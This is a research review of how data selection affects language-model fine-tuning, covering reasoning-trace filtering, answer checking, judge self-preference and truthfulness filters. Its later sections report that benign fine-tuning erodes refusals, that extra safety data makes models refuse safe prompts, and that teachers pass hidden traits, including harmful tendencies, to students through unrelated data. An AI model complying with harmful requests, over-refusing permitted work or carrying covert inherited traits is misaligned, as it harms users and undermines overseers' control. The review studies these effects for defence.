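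*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) is the closest recent study to vary both data source and selection, but it doesn't cover instruction tuning. Lago and colleagues used human-written and model-written examples for classifying sentiment and emotion, labelling parts of speech, and analysing sentence structure. They tracked the probability a model assigned to each example's correct label during training, and used this to sort the examples into easy, hard and ambiguous groups. They then trained models on the different groups and report that selection affected human-written and model-written data differently. This is a reason to doubt that the effects of data source and selection simply add up, but these tasks have short, fixed labels, so the result may not carry over to open-ended responses.

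A proper test for instruction tuning would start from one set of instructions with both human-written and model-written responses, as in the *SCAR* experiment. Researchers would apply the same filter to both sets of responses, keep the same share of each, and compare each selection with random samples. They would need many training runs, because testing additivity means comparing two gains, each calculated from two scores. If each score varies by about 1 point between runs, roughly as in the random draws of Xia, Yu and colleagues on OpenHermes, the difference between the two gains varies by about 2 points. One run of each model would barely be enough to detect the 4-point difference in the invented table, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 16 runs of each of the four models.

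## Do the same filters work on model-written reasoning?

Some filters still work on model-written reasoning. When the responses are long worked solutions by a reasoning model, filters that pick harder problems have usually beaten random selection. Checking the final answers has brought little or no gain in most tests. About 1,000 well-chosen examples can turn some models into strong reasoners, but this depends heavily on what the model learned before, and larger sets still give better results on hard problems.

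### What changes with long solutions

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, trying approaches, checking steps and correcting mistakes. Developers train other models on this text, called a reasoning trace, together with the final answer. In mathematics and programming, a filter can check the final answer without relying on a judge, because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and a developer can run a program against tests.

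The traces are also very long, so each example takes far more compute to generate and train on. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 11,600 tokens per trace in a sample of 12,000, about 22 times the length of the Stack Exchange answers in LIMA.

To check a solution, a program first has to find the final answer in the text, and this step can go wrong. Guha and colleagues scored one model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with two standard answer checkers. The model got 55.0 with one and 82.2 with the other. A filter that uses the wrong checker could discard many correct solutions.

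### Choosing 1,000 problems from 59,000

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They then cut the pool to 1,000 in three steps:

- For quality, they removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581. They took 384 examples directly from sources they trusted.
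- For difficulty, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve. This left 24,496.
- For diversity, they had a model sort the questions by branch of mathematics or science. They repeatedly picked a branch at random and drew a question from it, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 branches.

They didn't require correct answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct.

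The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored after training on different datasets. AIME is an American school competition, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over the branches | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three steps | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
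| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The three steps together beat random selection on every test, which is some evidence that filtering still helps on this kind of synthetic data. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the 13-point gap is four problems, and the comparison used only one random draw. On GPQA Diamond, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.6 points in favour of the chosen set to 2.5 points in favour of the random one. The chosen traces were probably also longer, which gives the model more text to learn from.

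Length alone doesn't explain the result, however. Training on the 1,000 longest traces gave the best GPQA score, 59.6, but lower math scores than training on the chosen set.

Training on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the chosen set, and did not clearly improve results. These figures don't include generating the 59,000 traces, nearly all of which were left out of the chosen set.

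Changing the teacher model made at least as much difference as choosing the questions. Guha and colleagues compared reasoning traces from three teachers on the same 1,000 questions. The model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 63.6 on GPQA. The score was 59.6 with Gemini's traces and 51.5 with Claude 3.7's.

In early 2025, the AIME score of 50.0 was higher than the 44.6 of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. By June 2025, a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on OpenThoughts data, scored 69.0 on the same test.

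### Knowledge already in the base model

*LIMO* used even fewer examples, just 817. It started with tens of millions of problems, dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. It collected solutions from people and several models, and selected correct ones that were well organized, explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work.

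After training on these demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved its score from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME 2024 and from 79.4 to 94.8 on MATH500. The designers hypothesize that a model with enough mathematics in its pretraining already has the knowledge it needs, so a few good demonstrations can show it how to use that knowledge if it has room to write long solutions.

"LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" tests whether a small training set works because the model already knows the mathematics. It trains the older Qwen1.5, which is the same size as Qwen2.5 but saw less and poorer mathematical text, on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5 scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH500. This is strong evidence that the success of a small set depends on the model. It doesn't show that Qwen1.5 lacks only knowledge, since the two models differ in other ways and the experiment didn't try a larger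 training set on Qwen1.5.

Harder problems also seemed to make better training data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME competitions. Training on the AIME problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5. That gain is partly due to training on problems from the same competition. But the AIME set also gave the best MATH500 score, 91.2, even though the other two sets came from the same source as that test.

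*LIMO* has no random baseline, and its comparison with larger sets is weak. It trained the same Qwen2.5 model on OpenThoughts-114K, an earlier set from Guha and colleagues' project, and that model averaged 70.4 on AIME 2024, MATH500 and a third competition test. The model trained on *LIMO*'s data averaged 81.3. But Guha and colleagues report 83.7 on the same three tests for their 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts-114K. The larger set may therefore have scored lower in *LIMO* because of how *LIMO* trained or tested the model.

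### Choosing questions, answers and a teacher

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which parts of a data pipeline matter. They worked on mathematics, code and science separately and changed one stage at a time. In each experiment, they built a set of 31,600 examples, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on it and averaged the model's scores on eight tests covering all three subjects. They kept the best-scoring option from each stage when they tested the next.

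The source of the questions made the largest difference. The best source of coding questions gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Whether a person or a model had written the questions mattered little. On the mathematics tests, the best model-written source scored 58.8 and the best human-written one 58.5. Combining many sources didn't help. Coding questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, against 36.4 for a mix of 16. This isn't strong evidence against diversity, because the lower-ranked sources were also worse on their own.

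Next came filters on the questions, which the researchers compared with random selection from the same sources.

| Questions | Winning filter | Tests in the same subject: random | Filtered | All eight tests: random | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Science | Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 44.6 | 50.9 | 33.8 | 35.9 |
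| Code | Hardest according to GPT-4o-mini | 28.6 | 27.7 | 39.7 | 43.0 |

The gains in mathematics and science are larger than most in the earlier sections. The code filter improved results in those two subjects but not in coding. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of filtering, because each winning filter was chosen from about a dozen by its results on the same tests. Only around half of the filters beat random selection. The filtered sets may also have contained more tokens, since a question that gets a long answer from GPT-4.1-mini probably gets a long trace from the teacher too.

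Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, repeated this kind of study on agents that repair software and work in a computer terminal. Choosing the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave an average score of 17.4, compared with 16.0 for those with the shortest responses and 14.1 for random tasks. Since both rules beat random selection, the random set was probably an unlucky draw. The benefit of choosing long responses may therefore be closer to the 1.4-point lead over short responses than to the 3.3-point lead over random tasks.

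Guha and colleagues also varied the number of answers per question. With 16 answers each, about 2,000 questions are enough for 31,600 examples. Scores were slightly lower than with one answer per question in mathematics (40.1 against 41.7) and slightly higher in science (36.2 against 35.0).

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems worked about as well as sampling four solutions to each of 16,000. Repeated sampling seems to have a limit, at least for agents. Raoof and colleagues found that extra attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 examples, while rewriting some of the tasks to add variety kept improving the results.

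The strongest model was again not the best teacher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in all three subjects, although R1 scored much higher on several of the tests. The student was also a Qwen model, and that similarity may explain part of QwQ-32B's advantage. In Raoof and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the tests but was the worst of five teachers. Its student averaged 11.9, while the student of GLM 4.7, an open model, averaged 18.2.

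### Whether to check the answers

To test the answer filters, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers in each subject, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. The next table gives averages over all eight tests.

| Answers used for training | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by a GPT model | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
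| In agreement with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Shortest | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Chosen by a small text classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

The researchers concluded that no filter was worth using and left this stage out of their final pipeline. They compared the filters with the last row, which has twice as many examples. That makes sense for a developer who already has the answers and can train on all of them, but the right comparison for testing whether a filter picks better examples is with the first row. Both correctness checks did worse than a random half in mathematics and science. They did better in code, but so did choosing the shortest answers or the longest ones, which again suggests an unlucky random draw.

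Other experiments in *OpenThoughts* gave mixed results. Removing unverified answers from OpenThoughts-114K lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.1 to 64.5. For code, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write tests for each program, then trained one model on 16,000 examples that passed and another on 16,000 random ones. The model trained on random examples scored higher on all three coding benchmarks.

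Checking may help so little because wrong solutions are still useful. Yu and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Student models trained only on the wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained only on the correct ones. On tests of coding, science and general knowledge, the two groups differed by about a point on average.

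The comparison isn't quite fair to the correct solutions, because the two sets contain different problems. As in rejection sampling, the correct solutions come mostly from easier problems and the wrong ones from harder problems. Training on harder problems may have made up for some of the harm from errors.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that students mainly learn how to work through a problem, for instance by splitting it into parts and continuing over many steps. A wrong calculation spoils the answer but leaves most of the method intact. They note that a student trained only on wrong solutions went from solving 13.1% of its training problems to 34.6%. If it had memorized the solutions, its accuracy should have fallen.

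An answer check also changes which problems stay in the set. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unchecked traces scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3. The checked set was smaller, but it had also lost many long attempts at hard problems. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a correct-only set has no traces for problems the teacher can't solve alone. Stricter checks remove even more examples. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), checking only the answer worked 5% to 11% better than having people also remove solutions with faulty reasoning, apparently because it left more examples.

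Some harmful reasoning traces pass the answer check. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for a solution that reaches it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared solutions written with and without this step, using the same model, problems and answer check. Training a model on its own solutions written after seeing the answer sharply lowered its accuracy, and the check couldn't detect the problem. They recommend not showing the teacher the answer at all.

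A correct answer can also follow from bad steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on medical reasoning traces, using questions that both versions answered correctly. Of the steps that could be classed as right or wrong, 22.1% were wrong before training and 37.5% after.

### Small sets and scale

The *s1* results suggest that 1,000 examples are nearly as good as 59,000, but Guha and colleagues, whose final set had 1.2 million examples, found that scores rose with set size from a few hundred examples to about a million. The kind of examples added may explain the difference. More than half of the questions in the *s1* pool were easy enough for one of two existing models to solve, whereas Guha and colleagues added more questions from their best sources after filtering.

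The benefit of more data also depends on the test. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 traces, scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 and 94.3 on MATH500, compared with 50.0 and about 93 for *s1*. The teacher models differ, so not all of the 23-point AIME gap comes from the amount of data. But a test like MATH500, where both models score close to the maximum, can make a small training set look sufficient when it isn't.

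More data can partly make up for a weaker starting point. Guha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 100,000 examples. On MATH500, Llama rose from 43.2 to 83.8, while Qwen rose from 70.6 to 89.0. On AIME 2024, a harder test, Llama rose from 4.7 to 37.0, while Qwen rose from 15.0 to 54.3. Llama closed most of the gap on MATH500 but remained well behind on AIME 2024.

Newer work also supports the idea that training draws out existing abilities. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and the models still improved on other problems. This result fits *LIMO*'s hypothesis, but *LIMO*'s filter would have removed all of those training problems. Hard problems may be useful partly because they lead to long, careful solutions, and not because the model needs to learn their answers.

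The evidence on length is partly consistent with this. When Guha and colleagues removed traces longer than 8,192 tokens, the average score fell from 51.4 to 42.3, although the set also became smaller. Raoof and colleagues got their best agent results by dropping traces with fewer than five turns, even when they matched the number of training tokens. However, in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), removing the DeepSeek-R1 traces that most often switched to another approach, with words such as "Alternatively", gave better results than using the full set. Removing the longest traces instead did not produce the same gain. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common view that longer traces are better, but also cites work in which very short and very long traces both did worse, and the best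 length fell as models became more capable.

The best filter may therefore depend on the student. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) trained students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on solutions that varied in how probable they were under the student. Probable solutions, the kind that GRAPE selects, brought faster and steadier gains early in training, especially for the smaller models. Improbable solutions became more useful for the larger models when training continued longer, so a filter chosen in a short trial on a small model could be the wrong one for a long run on a large model.

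## What do quality filters miss?

A model trained on examples that score high for helpfulness can still state falsehoods confidently, comply with harmful requests or pick up a preference nobody intended. Most graders score how a response reads, so fluent, confident answers often score well even when they are wrong. Some of what a student model learns doesn't appear in the text of the examples, so a filter that reads them can't remove it. Developers have partial remedies for each of these problems, but most involve changing the judge, the training method or the mix of data. A stricter quality threshold would do little.

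### Students that copy a teacher's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The student models had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the tuned model 81%. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83% of the time. In one example, a student model's explanation of a machine-learning method had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong.

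The researchers measured factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of short questions that Wikipedia can answer. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples written to resemble the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered both scores. Some of that loss may come from the format of the answers, because the test counts only exact matches and a student model may put the right answer inside a longer sentence. But the students didn't improve on MMLU either, where the answers are multiple-choice. Adding more imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while using a larger base model raised them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a student needs either a better base model or far more data to match its teacher across a broad range of tasks.

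Later distillation has improved students' abilities as well as their style, at least in the subjects its data cover. Llama 3.1 8B became much better at mathematics when Guha and colleagues trained it on 100,000 reasoning traces. This fits the 2023 result, in which targeted data worked, but it doesn't show that students now pick up a teacher's general knowledge. At their average length, the traces total about a billion tokens, compared with 150 million in the largest imitation set, and Llama 3.1 was also a better base model.

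### Judges that prefer their own style

A model judge wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because GPT-4's ratings of the students followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Model judges also tend to favour their own answers. A judge may score its own answer highly because that answer really is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score with a separate "gold" judgment of the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares judges with each other. Eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This was true even of judges whose answers were among the weakest.

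A student can benefit from this bias if the judge is also its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts. They tuned a separate student on each set, then had all three models judge the students against each other. For teachers $A$ and $B$, their measure of bias is

$$
\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)
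$$

where $W_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge $A$ gives its own student, and $\bar{W}_A$ is the average of the win rates that this student gets from judges $A$ and $B$. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, each average is 50% and the bias is 12/50, or 24%. The next table shows the results in percent, averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
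|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The bias was large only in the pairs that included Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences. When asked, the judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Each student had evidently learned a recognizable style, which its judge may have rewarded without identifying the source.

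How a judge's preference for its own style affects a filter depends on who wrote the pool. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any response in its own style. If that judge also wrote the whole pool, every response gets the bonus and the ranking stays the same, but a threshold of 4.5 admits responses that deserve only 4.0. If several teachers wrote the pool, the judge will choose some of its own responses over better ones, and the student will learn more of the judge's style. If the same judge then tests the student, the filter will seem to work better than it does. A random baseline doesn't correct for this, because a random sample contains less of the judge's style. Li and colleagues found that the bias rose with the share of the judge's own data in the training set.

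The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. The bias fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series by the same companies. Tests with definite answers also help, since mathematical questions showed the least bias.

The evidence on removing style is mixed. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style before judging, the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A separate test against human preferences measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own students' answers than wrongly rejected them. Paraphrasing didn't reduce that gap, which was 17.8 points without it and 18.7 with it. The gap fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a held-out set of examples to correct the judge's scores.

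### Claims the student has no basis for

Training on an accurate response can still make a model less truthful if the response states facts that are new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues found this with short factual questions. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a filter that tries to avoid this problem in ordinary instruction data by keeping examples whose content is already familiar to the model.

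The untuned student first writes several responses to each instruction. NOVA measures how much they vary, groups those with the same meaning, and finds the group that best matches the response in the dataset. Its familiarity score is

$$
F = \frac{k/K}{V}
$$

where $K$ is the number of responses the student wrote, $k$ is the number in the matching group, and $V$ measures the variation among all of them. If eight of ten responses agree with the dataset, the top of the fraction is 0.8. If none do, it is zero. Choosing by familiarity alone reduced false statements but made the model worse at following instructions, so NOVA averages each example's familiarity rank with its rank under a reward model for quality.

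The next table shows factual accuracy scores for biographies written by models tuned on parts of Alpaca. The model tuned on the full set scored 42.4.

| Share of Alpaca kept | IFD | NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 46.8 |
| 15% | 42.2 | 45.9 |

NOVA scored higher than IFD at every selection size, but IFD achieved most of the same improvement at 5%, even though it doesn't measure truthfulness. Scores under both methods fell as the selections grew, so part of the gain probably comes from training on less data. The comparison doesn't include a random 5% sample, which would have shown how much.

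Familiar claims can also be false. If a base model always gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma, NOVA will treat the same mistake in a training example as familiar. The reward model might catch it. If it doesn't, a developer has to check the claim against an outside source.

### Weaker refusals

Tuning on harmless-looking data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned the official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. On one test, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 11% to 62%. Their analysis suggests that the tuned model could still recognize harmful requests but had become more willing to comply with requests in general.

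Ordinary toxicity filters miss the examples responsible because they look harmless. Zhang and colleagues designed a filter for this problem, and removing the fifth of the data that it rated riskiest cut the rate to 32.5%, about half the rate without filtering but still three times the original. General quality scores can even favor data that makes models less safe. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, some rewritten answers produced safer models than the originals did, but reward models often scored the rewritten answers lower.

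Some quality rules may delete refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical refusal from its training data that begins "I'm sorry" and is 48 words long. Evol-Instruct's rule against short responses containing "sorry" would discard it.

Adding safety examples helps considerably. Bianchi and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and gave it malicious instructions. Of the first 50 answers they checked, 44 were unsafe. They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, most of them refusals. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough to make the model much less harmful, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions.

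Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 of them, it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

That experiment started from a base model, which had little safety training to lose. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests. After ordinary tuning on grade-school mathematics, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. A method that repeats some of the earlier safety examples and penalizes the model for changing its outputs on them kept compliance to 0.5%, but lowered mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%.

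In a harder test, a tenth of the tuning data was harmful:

| Method | Harmful requests answered (%) | Accuracy in mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 76.7 | 22.4 |
| Mixing in safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues did | 5.8 | 21.4 |
| Repeating safety examples with a penalty | 2.3 | 20.8 |

The last method used 250 safety examples, equal to 5% of the mathematics data, and 50 worked almost as well. But it made the model refuse 14.4% of safe requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary tuning. A developer therefore needs to test whether the model answers harmful requests and whether it refuses safe ones.

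### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list, which was 23% to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers tuned a student on the remaining lists, without that prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal. It tended to name the teacher's animal more often than a control student tuned on lists from an ordinary teacher. Traits also passed through code and reasoning traces, and they included a tendency toward harmful behaviour.

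*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect, though the results varied widely. With Qwen2.5 7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a pro-Trump teacher did so in about 78%. Some students chose an animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured it, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

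An invented example shows why reading the data doesn't reveal this kind of bias. Suppose an ordinary teacher model continues a certain list of numbers with 547 once in 1,000 tries, and an owl-loving teacher does so 1.2 times on average. Either teacher could have written a list with 547, and the list is a valid answer, so a grader has no reason to reject it. But over thousands of lists, many small differences like this push the student's weights toward the owl-loving teacher's choices. If the student and teacher share a base model, the weight change that reproduces those choices may also reproduce the love of owls behind them. A different base model would connect numbers and owls differently, so the same lists would be less likely to pass on the trait.

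Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher model's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, though a better classifier might detect more differences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that removed the effect by ignoring the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions. In normal distillation, however, the student has the most to learn from those same tokens.

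Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect reliably passes on traits. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA's small set of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. Still, LoRA is very common, and the original study found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service tunes them, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies.

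The most obvious precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model. That isn't possible when a developer trains a model on its own output, as Meta did for parts of Llama 3. It also may not be fully reliable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as they do in general instruction data.

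Checking answers isn't enough to stop the effect. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had animal-loving teachers solve grade-school mathematics problems, then removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Some students still picked up the preference. Paraphrasing the problems often failed to prevent this, but a change to the training loss worked better:

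$$
L = L_{\text{tuning}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{student})
$$

The last term measures how far the student's predictions have moved from those of the model it started as. Its weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first pass over the data and then falls steadily to zero by the end of the third. Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late.

On average over five models, ordinary tuning on the mathematics data raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points, and the penalty reduced this to 0.9. Most of the effect came from Gemma 3 4B, where the penalty cut the increase from 13.3 points to 4.1. The average gain in mathematics was almost the same (22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it), but Llama 3 8B lost about a fifth of its gain. The method doesn't require knowing which trait to look for, so it can't separate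 unwanted traits from useful skills. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that too strong a penalty also limited what the student learned about mathematics.
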